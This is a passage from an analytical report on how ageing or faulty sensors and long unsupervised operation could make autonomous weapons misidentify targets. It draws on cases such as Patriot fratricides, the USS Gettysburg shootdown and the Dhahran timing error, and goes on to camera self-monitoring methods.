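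Other false tracks did not lead to a shootdown. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, describes a screen that showed nonexistent incoming missiles and displayed friendly aircraft as missiles. The operators had to wonder which targets were real. In another incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

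Training made these errors harder to catch. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track other aircraft. The Defense Science Board added that operators had learned to trust the software. It also found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. The Board recommended repairing the system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control.

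The Army later required Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. This rule protects a friendly aircraft if Patriot classifies it as an aircraft. It would not by itself have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified both as missiles.

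### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for a group of US Navy ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to land on the carrier. The cruiser had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

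A year later, the Navy published its investigation with many passages blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its findings on the equipment. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks. The IFF system intermittently displayed old data, failed to show encrypted replies or failed to match replies to the radar tracks that ships shared with one another. Nobody had properly reported these failures up the chain of command.

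The cruiser had also operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had returned three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's attack on Houthi targets. According to a timeline from the investigation published by Marine Corps Times, the attack aircraft took off at around 5 p.m. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and returned just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders switched some of the aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain.

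Other sources of information were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the ship's control room and did not know about the IFF malfunction. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

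The cruiser fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The crew of the first jet, which was serving as a tanker, saw a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet accelerated and prepared to eject, but the second missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

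Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice channel. For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer responsible for the group's watch gave no order to hold fire. The second crew probably survived because of distance and their own speed, not because a safeguard worked.

Here too, a sign that a contact was friendly was lost, and the unknown contact was then read as hostile. The case also shows why a silent fault can do more harm than an obvious one. If the watch had known that IFF was unreliable, they could have inferred very little from the missing replies. But the investigation found that they acted on a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. An autonomous weapon without a health monitor would have the same problem, because its identification rule would treat a missing reply as valid evidence.

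But the case is weak evidence about ageing hardware or autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, can engage targets without a human under defined conditions. Here, though, the captain decided to fire, and the investigation held him responsible. It also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

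The IFF trouble was also partly a software problem. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had found it across the fleet, not just on cruisers, and had worked with industry to fix the software. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A new ship with the same software could have had the same problem.

The Patriot and Gettysburg cases cast doubt on Ramos's argument that autonomous weapons may work in the sky because it has little clutter and objects there are "straightforward" to tell apart. Even if the sky contains fewer objects than a city street, a radar track carries little detail, so identification depends heavily on a few signals that can fail.

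### The false missile warnings of 1980

In June 1980, a single faulty chip made US command posts display false warnings of a nuclear attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes the incident.

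NORAD sent messages continuously to test its communication lines. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in a device that prepared these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after about half an hour.

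This case is closest to a false path, because a wrong number made a harmless situation look like an attack. The match is inexact because no friendly object was on the screen. Several independent checks stopped the false alarm. Officers saw that the satellites and radars were detecting no missiles, that different command posts displayed different numbers, and that the supposed attack followed no logical pattern. They also called NORAD, whose screens showed nothing because their data came through a different channel.

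The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to the president, reports that engineers changed the software after the 3 June error to recognise it if it recurred. When it did recur on 6 June, the new software did not immediately identify it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Later changes included a new format for test messages, better error checks and a screen showing NORAD what it was sending.

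The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, attributes some of the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to "worn out computer chips", but the Senate report says only that the chip was faulty. Investigators found tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses concluded that the tarnish had not caused the malfunction. The evidence does not establish that the chip failed because of age, but the case shows that a hardware fault can produce a false warning even when every sensor works.

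American missile warning is an example of a very low base rate. From the beginning of 1979 to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and none was an attack. Hart and Goldwater describe the balance between missing a launch and overloading the system with false indications as a continuing problem. Officers could handle so many alarms because an alarm led to a discussion, not automatically to a counterattack.

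### No documented direct case

There appears to be no public record of an ageing sensor causing an autonomous weapon to attack its own side. A direct case would require evidence that the weapon's own sensor had degraded, that this made the weapon mistake a friendly person or vehicle for a threat, and that it then attacked without a further human decision. None of the investigations above establishes all three.

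Newer incidents have not yet filled the gap. In 2026, friendly fire brought down three US F-15s during the war with Iran. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most early accounts blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, while others blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. On 4 December 2026, a US pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is still under way, and the preliminary statement mentions no sensor fault.

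The lack of a public case is fairly weak evidence that such accidents are uncommon. Few weapons have operated autonomously for long periods, and a loitering munition destroys its camera when it attacks. Militaries may also release their findings late or only in part. The report on the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

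Public summaries can omit equipment faults. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to too little joint training, poor backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, which became public only because the Navy also released the longer investigation.

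## Why does long operation without supervision raise the danger?

The longer a machine runs without inspection, the more time a fault has to appear, grow and do harm before anyone notices. Small errors add up, repairs come late or never, and conditions may become different from those in testing. Identical machines can also develop the same fault at about the same time. But most armed drones fly for only minutes or hours, so the concern applies mainly to weapons that stand guard, patrol or lie in storage for months or years.

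### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged the missile because its computer was looking for it in the wrong place. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a time calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

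The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, 0.000110011001100..., and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. As Arnold (1996) explains in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, this made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095, so the clock lost that fraction of a second with every tenth it counted. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, which gives a total error of

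0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and ignores everything outside that area, called the range gate. An error in time therefore moves the gate away from the missile. GAO gives these figures:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
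| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the shift reached 50% and the system could no longer track a Scud. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The same report gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

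The failure came from a rounding error combined with an incomplete software change. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times contain almost the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres. But Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, found that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion for ballistic missiles without inserting it everywhere the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of 0.34 seconds.

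The Patriot failure came from software drift, not worn-out parts, and it resulted in a missed target, not an attack on friendly forces. Restarting the system takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, which would have cleared the error. A restart might still not have saved the soldiers, because Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The case is good evidence that a tiny error can become serious over a long run, but weaker evidence about the danger of operating without supervision, because the battery had a crew.

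Hardware errors can accumulate in a similar way, but a restart cannot repair faulty hardware. A drone without satellite navigation may estimate its position by adding up its own movements. If its compass is wrong by one degree, it will be about 1.7 kilometres off course after 100 kilometres. It can correct this by comparing landmarks with stored pictures, but only if its camera still produces clear images.

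### Late repairs and new conditions

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a simple calculation would have given the 20-hour limit, but GAO found that officials never did it. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long.

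They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Israelis had found the error because they connected data recorders to their Patriot batteries. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders did not use external ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. An unattended machine has the same problem unless it stores or transmits data about its own performance, because nobody is there to notice a gradual change.

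The Army was also using the Patriot in conditions it was not designed for. It was meant to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, from sites the battery would leave after a few hours. In the Gulf, Patriots stayed in permanent positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. Both changes made the time error more harmful. After four hours, the error would be about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at twice the speed of sound travels only about 9 metres in that time.

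When a camera stands outdoors for a year, its lens wears as the seasons change. The truck in the earlier example scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.6. If haze on the lens and snow each lowered the score by 0.12, either one alone would leave it at 0.70, and the detector would still keep the truck. If the two losses add up, a hazy camera in snow would give the truck a score of 0.58, and the detector would discard it. Testing a worn lens in summer and a new lens in winter would miss this failure.

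### Hidden faults and the inspection interval

Engineers have a simple formula for the time that hidden faults remain in a system. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it for safety equipment, such as a device that stops a storage tank from overflowing. If *λ* is the rate of hidden faults per hour and *τ* the number of hours between inspections, the average chance that a fault is present is approximately

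*λτ* / 2.

The product *λτ* is roughly the chance that a fault appears between two inspections. On average it appears halfway through, so it remains for half of the interval. The exact result for a constant fault rate is

1 − (1 − e^(−*λτ*)) / (*λτ*),

which matters only when the interval is long.

Suppose, for illustration, that a camera develops one hidden fault per 50,000 hours, or about one every 5.7 years. The table gives the exact results for several inspection intervals.

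| Time between inspections | Average chance of a hidden fault | Chance just before the next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.024% | 0.048% |
| One month | 0.73% | 1.4% |
| One year | 8.3% | 16% |
| Five years | 33% | 58% |

The short formula gives 8.8% for yearly inspections, close to the exact 8.3%. Inspecting yearly instead of daily therefore makes the machine about 350 times as likely to have a hidden fault at a random moment, although the camera is no worse.

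These are the probabilities that a fault exists, not that the machine attacks the wrong target, and many faults have no effect on a decision. But a sentry weapon has to classify everyone who passes, so a fault has far more opportunities to affect a decision than one in a tank's overflow protection, which has to work only when the tank is about to overflow, perhaps less than once a year.

The formula also assumes that the fault rate is constant and that each inspection leaves the equipment as good as new. Neither assumption holds for equipment that wears, because old parts tend to fail more often and inspectors rarely replace every aged part. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, also call it "overly optimistic for many applications" to assume that tests reveal every hidden fault.

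Missing even a small share of faults greatly raises the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose the daily check of the same camera finds 90% of faults, and the other 10% remain until a yearly workshop visit. The average chance of a hidden fault is then about 0.9%, nearly 40 times the figure for a perfect daily check, and almost all of it comes from the faults that the daily check misses. Frequent inspections can therefore give false reassurance if the test is poor.

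A fault can remain dangerous after it is found if nobody can repair it. Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a safety valve in an undersea well, which crews test every six months. The valve develops eight faults per million hours, and a repair takes a month because the owner first has to hire a special rig. The well is unprotected about 1.8% of the time because of faults that nobody has found yet, and about another 0.6% of the time while it waits for repairs. An uncrewed ship in mid-ocean may have to wait much longer than a month. The wait adds no danger if the equipment stays in a safe state until the repair, which for a weapon presumably means that it cannot fire.

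### Identical machines with the same fault

Spare parts protect a machine only if they do not all fail together. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of shared faults on a group of three identical sensors, of which at least two must work. Each sensor develops on average one hidden fault per million hours and is inspected once a year. If 10% of faults have a cause that affects all three sensors, these faults account for about 87% of the chance that the group has failed. That chance is more than six times what it would be if every fault were independent.

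FAA (2015), an order from the American aviation regulator, warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous running. A software counter in each generator control unit would overflow, and the units would all shut down at the same moment. The counters probably count hundredths of a second, because 2³¹ hundredths is 248.6 days. Having several generators does not protect against this failure if their counters all started together.

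Boeing said it had seen the problem only in the laboratory and that no aircraft in service had experienced it, according to IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power*. But the 787 had other faults of this kind. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) warned that all three flight control modules might reset together after 22 days. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) warned that the function that checks whether data are out of date could stop working after 51 days of continuous power, possibly without any warning. This may be the most worrying of the three faults for a machine that runs unattended, because the part that fails is itself a safety check.

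Drives that store data can also fail together. The Register (2019) reported that certain solid-state drives from Hewlett Packard Enterprise would fail after 32,768 hours, or about 3.7 years, and that nobody could then recover the data. The company warned that drives which had entered service together "will likely fail nearly simultaneously", so a second copy on a drive of the same age would have been little help.

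All these faults were in software, and regular restarts or updates could prevent them. Physical wear is less synchronised. Two cameras from the same factory will not go out of focus in the same hour, because their adhesive, temperature and exposure to dust differ slightly. If someone inspects the fleet regularly, the first failures can serve as a warning for the rest. Without inspections, a whole batch with weak seals could fog up over one wet winter before anyone examined a unit.

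### Harm before someone intervenes

The argument so far concerns how likely a fault is. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, examines how much harm follows. Its central idea is "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon can do before a person can correct or stop it. That harm depends on the weapon's explosive power and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long it takes someone to intervene.

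Scharre classifies weapons by how humans control them. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each attack. A supervised weapon continues unless a person stops it. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene in time. People may fail to prevent the first mistake under any of these arrangements, but someone who sees it can usually prevent the next.

To isolate the effect of control, Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could use the same sensor and software, and supposes that all of them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

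- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. It has little time to find a wrong one, and the operator can decide not to fire another.
- The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, and operators may be unable to recall it, but it can attack only once.
- A hypothetical drone that asks permission before each shot can also search a wide area, but its operator can refuse every wrong target.
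- The same drone without an operator could continue attacking until it ran out of missiles. It might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

The argument applies to worn parts as well as to software errors, because it does not depend on why the sensor fails. Suppose a sentry weapon with a scratched lens makes a wrong attack every two days on average. A supervisor could stop it after the first, but if nobody intervenes for a month, there could be about 15 wrong attacks, provided the ammunition lasts. The victims' comrades would probably raise the alarm much sooner, but they would still need a way to stop the weapon.

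A person also needs time to understand what has gone wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator light failed. The operators were present throughout, but took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the valve was open. An operator watching a distant weapon through the weapon's own damaged camera could have similar trouble.

Scharre warns that a fleet of identical autonomous weapons could fail together and cause "mass fratricide", the killing of many friendly troops. Human mistakes are more varied, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once. Scharre also describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The crossing was predictable, but testing had not revealed how the software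 would react to it.

Suppose an army has 50 identical weapons, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous fault. The average number of faulty weapons is 0.5, whether or not the faults are related. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more weapons are faulty at once is less than one in ten billion. If a single cause affects every weapon, there is a 1% chance that all 50 are faulty. The failure rate of a single weapon is 1% in both cases, so measuring it does not show which case applies.

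Scharre bases this part of the argument mainly on software, which is the same in every copy. The argument is less convincing for scratches and loose brackets, which differ from one machine to the next, than for a bad batch of parts or a rule that treats every poor image as a threat. All the weapons would share that rule even if their lenses wore out at different times.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

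When Scharre wrote in 2016, fully autonomous weapons were mostly hypothetical. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once it was close, it selected its own exact target, most likely the propane tanks, but it hit a wall before reaching the target and exploded. One of the dead, 19-year-old university student Tetiana Bubynets, had tried to run away.

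Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was controlling the drone. It belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone that struck was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the stored terrain pictures that helped it stay on course and the code for the types of target it was trained to recognise.

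The evidence comes largely from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but not of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the modules the reporters photographed were Jetson Orins. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

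If the investigators are right, the drone could not receive orders from the moment of launch, so nobody could have stopped it even if they had seen it heading for the wall. A drone without a communications link also sends no data back. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted on such missions, even afterwards. If so, a military worried about ageing cameras might learn nothing from a failed flight about the camera that failed.

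Neither news report mentions that the drone's hardware had decayed. Its operators had deliberately sent it to a civilian petrol station, so it did not mistake a friend for an enemy. The strike is therefore evidence that weapons without a recall option are already in use, but not that worn sensors have caused one to malfunction.

### Short flights and fallible supervisors

One good reason to doubt that long unsupervised operation is a major problem for today's weapons is that few of them operate for long. The table applies the same illustrative rate of one fault per 50,000 hours to a single mission.

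| System | Longest time away | Chance that a new fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | 0.00015% |
| Harpy loitering munition | About 2.5 hours | 0.005% |
| Scharre's hypothetical drone | 24 hours | 0.05% |
| Defiant, the uncrewed ship designed for a year at sea | One year | 16% |

The HARM and the Harpy find their targets by radar signals rather than images, but their flight times are a useful guide to those of other missiles and loitering munitions. Enemy fire, jamming and bad weather are much greater risks to such a weapon than a part wearing out during its only flight.

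A munition of this kind ages mostly in storage. The wear that slows transistors has little effect there, because a chip without power has no voltage on them. Cosmic rays still create hot pixels, although at sea level the eight-megapixel car camera discussed earlier would develop only about 60 in ten years at its lower gain setting. In an unheated depot, daily temperature changes also strain solder and adhesive, and moisture may get past old seals.

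Suppose faults appear in storage at a tenth of the earlier rate, or one per 500,000 hours. After ten years, a munition would have a 16% chance of containing a fault, about 3,000 times the chance that a new one appears during a Harpy's flight. The true storage rate could be much higher or lower. The danger is fairly easy to reduce, though, because someone normally handles a munition before launch and could test its camera then. The danger is greater if troops take hundreds of old munitions from the same depot in an emergency and launch them without a proper test.

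The other reason for doubt is that human supervision is not very reliable. A person approved the Patriot's shot at the British Tornado in 2003. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". Army researchers call this automation bias, in which people place unwarranted trust in a machine and in effect hand control to it.

People also leave known faults unrepaired, even in systems with human crews. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the military had never properly fixed the IFF problems behind its 2005 findings, and nobody had properly reported the equipment faults on USS Gettysburg.

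Human intervention can make a minor sensor fault worse. In 2009, the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was in no immediate danger, but the pilots misunderstood its behaviour and made a series of errors that crashed it, killing all 228 people on board. Kramer reports that some experts even argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because an imperfect system can still assess a target before it strikes, which an ordinary shell cannot do.

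These cases weaken the claim that a human supervisor would have prevented a particular accident. They weaken Scharre's argument less, because it is about limiting the harm after something has gone wrong. A supervisor who wrongly approves one attack can still learn from it and refuse the next. People can also notice that a result makes no sense. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

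### Where the worry remains

The concern is strongest for a weapon that spends months outdoors, gets few inspections and can attack without approval. A fixed sentry gun or border robot at a remote post would be such a weapon if its owners let it fire by itself. It uses cameras, friendly people pass it regularly, and its lens and mount are exposed to the weather all year. The danger is smaller if a person has to approve each shot, but that person may be relying on the same degraded images the machine uses.

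Uncrewed ships such as the Defiant may also face this danger, because salt could damage all their cameras on a long voyage. An armed ship would be safer if it kept a reliable radio link and needed permission to fire, and most dangerous if it could still use its weapons after losing the link. Legal limits on how long a weapon may operate would matter more for such a ship than for a drone that lands after an hour.

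Reusable drones are a less obvious case of long operation. Each flight may last only two hours, but 500 flights add up to 1,000 hours, and the camera is also exposed to vibration and hard landings. The danger depends partly on whether anyone properly tests the camera between flights or merely recharges the battery. Research on ageing cameras has little relevance to naval mines, since most of them do not rely on vision.

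## How can a system detect that its own vision is failing?

A system can test its camera's electronics, photograph a target of known appearance, compare the camera with another sensor, or track a measurement over weeks to catch slow change. Every method misses some faults, and a single picture is often not enough to identify one, because a worn lens and a hazy day can look the same. One fault classifier for car cameras reached about 97% accuracy on test images, but it was built to detect sudden faults, not gradual wear. Monitors can also fail in everyday use. The American road safety regulator is investigating crashes in which Tesla's software apparently warned drivers of poor camera visibility too late or not at all.

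### Why one picture is often not enough

In the notation used earlier, the camera *g* turns a scene *s* into an image *x* = *g*(*s*). A health monitor must detect whether *g* has changed. It may be unable to do this from *x* alone, because a good camera in fog and a camera with a hazy lens in clear air can produce nearly the same image.

With more information, a monitor can distinguish a camera fault from a change in the scene. If the scene is known, any change in the picture must come from the camera. A second sensor has a different *g*, so a fault in the first is unlikely to affect both in the same way. Watching over time also helps, because fog lifts within hours or days, while a scratch stays. A monitor that has only the current picture must assume what a normal scene looks like.

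### Built-in tests and reference targets

Built-in tests check a camera's electronics without relying on the scene in front of it. Many image sensors can send a stored test pattern in place of a picture, and if the processor receives anything else, the cable or the interface is faulty. A checksum, a number calculated from all the values in a frame, reveals whether any of them changed on the way to the processor. A frame counter reveals a frozen picture, which might show an empty road while a truck is driving along it. These tests need few resources and seldom give false alarms, but they cannot detect a cracked lens, because the test pattern never passes through it.

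Hot pixels need a different test. A camera with a shutter can close it and take a long exposure in the dark, and software can then list every pixel that still registers light. This adds pixels damaged since the factory made its list. Without a shutter, software can look for points that stay brighter than their neighbours over thousands of frames. That works well on a moving vehicle, but with a fixed camera the software may also flag a distant street lamp, because the lamp stays in the same place in every frame.

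A reference target tests the lens as well. Suppose someone puts up a board with a black and white pattern 20 metres from a sentry camera. Software can measure how sharply black changes to white and whether the board still appears in the right place in the image. If the eight-megapixel camera from the earlier examples tilts by half a degree, the board shifts by about 32 pixels in the image, which is easy to detect. The board mainly tests the part of the image it appears in, so a scratch that affects another part may go unnoticed. The board also needs light and occasional cleaning, and a patrol vehicle can use one only at its depot.

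### Image-quality measures

Some monitors measure blur and noise in ordinary images. A general quality score is of limited use, because degradation that a person notices may not affect the object detector. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore linked the measurements to detection accuracy. Before the camera went into service, they added simulated blur and noise to images, ran two object detectors on them and recorded the average precision at each level. In service, a neural network estimates the blur and noise in each new image, and software looks up the expected average precision.

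The network estimates blur using the modulation transfer function, the share of a pattern's contrast that survives in the picture. A sharp lens keeps most of the contrast in coarse and fine patterns, but blur reduces it in fine patterns first. The network estimates this share at eight levels of fineness, both horizontally and vertically, in squares 192 pixels wide. Because it examines each square separately, it can detect blur that affects only part of the picture.

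The system can also correct some of the blur it finds. Halving the exposure time halves motion blur, but the camera then has to double its gain to keep the picture equally bright, which doubles the noise in the researchers' model. Software chooses the exposure with the best expected precision. Detectors tolerate noise better than motion blur, so a shorter exposure often helps. The system ran in real time on a ground vehicle.

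The study's main limitation for ageing cameras is that it covers only effects that vary with time, assuming that calibration has removed the constant ones. Wear that develops after the last calibration changes little from day to day, but no calibration has removed it. The correction also has to suit the cause. If creeping solder has moved the image sensor out of focus, a shorter exposure adds noise and does not reduce the blur. Quality measures are also less reliable for plain scenes, since a snowfield contains little fine detail even through a perfect lens.

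### Classifiers trained on known faults

A fault classifier is trained on labelled examples to recognise dirt, ice or a broken sensor. The most complete published example is part of *VALISENS*, a German research system that combines sensors on two vehicles with sensors on roadside masts. Its designers built the classifier for faults that immediately affect the picture: bad weather, lenses blocked by dirt, ice or fogging, and permanent defects in the image sensor. They chose this focus because the temperature tests mentioned earlier had shown no significant gradual optical loss.

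The researchers trained the classifier on recordings from their reliability tests and labelled public driving images. When they had too few examples of a fault, they damaged or obstructed cameras to produce more. The classifier works on raw images and can give one image several fault labels. Of the four models they compared, ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 97.2%. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reached 84.2% and took about eight times as long.

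The advertised accuracy of "over 97%" was achieved by a model called ConvNeXt. The designers chose another model, MViT, which scored 96.7% but did better on datasets it was not trained on. That seems the right choice for a monitor that will work outdoors, where performance on unfamiliar data matters more than half a percentage point on familiar data.

Even with this accuracy, most alarms in service could be false if faults are rare. Suppose one camera in 1,000 is faulty and the classifier errs on 3.3% of pictures from healthy and faulty cameras alike. Only about one alarm in 35 would then come from a faulty camera. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of the errors, but not those that a particular scene causes every time. The accuracy figure also combines all kinds of fault, so it could hide poor results on a rare one. It doesn't cover slow wear, which the designers did not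 train the classifier to find.

In a separate road experiment, the researchers measured how lens damage affected the object detector. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Lens | Pictures | F1 score | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 0.74 | 65% |
| Broken | 50 | 0.59 | 54% |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 51 | 0.34 | 28% |

These results come from real damage on a real road, which is rare in this field, although 161 pictures is a small sample. They support having a monitor, since a covered lens lowered the detector's score by more than half. They do not show how well the monitor works, because the scores measure only the detector, not how often the fault classifier detected the broken or covered lens.

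Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, combines twelve kinds of camera degradation into one health score that should fall before detection visibly suffers. The score multiplies the separate values, adjusted for risk, so that one severe fault dominates. Without the risk adjustment, eleven values of 1 and one of 0.1 multiply to 0.1, while their average is 0.93. The drawback is that trivial faults can also lower the score sharply, since twelve values of 0.95 multiply to 0.54. The score outperformed image-quality measures, the detector's own confidence and a test for unfamiliar inputs. Aher trained it on synthetic damage, and it worked on real pictures of bad weather without retraining. It is not yet known whether it works on worn cameras.

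### Comparison with other sensors

If a lidar repeatedly detects a vehicle that the camera should also detect but doesn't, one of the two sensors is probably faulty. Comparing sensors can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, and it doesn't require labelled examples of each fault. As with duplicate processors, the system needs a third sensor to infer which one is probably wrong.

Healthy sensors also disagree. In daytime tests for *VALISENS*, average precision was 63% for colour images, 50% for thermal images and 60% for the two combined, although at night the combination did better than either alone. An alarm for every disagreement would therefore sound constantly. A system can more usefully record how often its sensors disagree in good conditions and look for an increase over weeks.

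The vehicles and masts in *VALISENS* also exchange lists of detected objects by radio, with a delay of at most 5 milliseconds in the tests. They do this to detect people hidden behind other objects, but the same lists could reveal a failing camera if a mast kept reporting pedestrians that a car missed despite having a clear view of them. This method is less promising for a weapon, because an enemy may jam the radio or send false reports.

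A system can also compare its sensors to check their alignment. The edges of a building in the lidar data should coincide with its edges in the camera image, and if they move apart, one sensor has shifted. However, a camera and a lidar on the same loose bracket will tilt together, so the edges will still line up. Checking against a distant landmark avoids this problem. On a moving vehicle, software can use the point where parallel road edges appear to meet, averaged over many journeys to allow for hills and heavy loads.

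Many systems automatically correct their stored camera angle when an alignment check finds an error. This is useful, but it can hide a bracket that is slowly working loose, because each correction is small and the picture always seems properly aligned. The system should also record the total correction since installation and raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A test for unfamiliar inputs doesn't need examples of faults. Software runs many healthy pictures through the network and records the internal numbers, or features, that describe each one. It then measures how far a new picture's features *f* are from the average *μ*. One common measure is

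*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*),

where Σ describes how the features normally vary together. If they vary independently, *d*² is the sum of the squared distances in standard deviations, the usual unit of normal variation.

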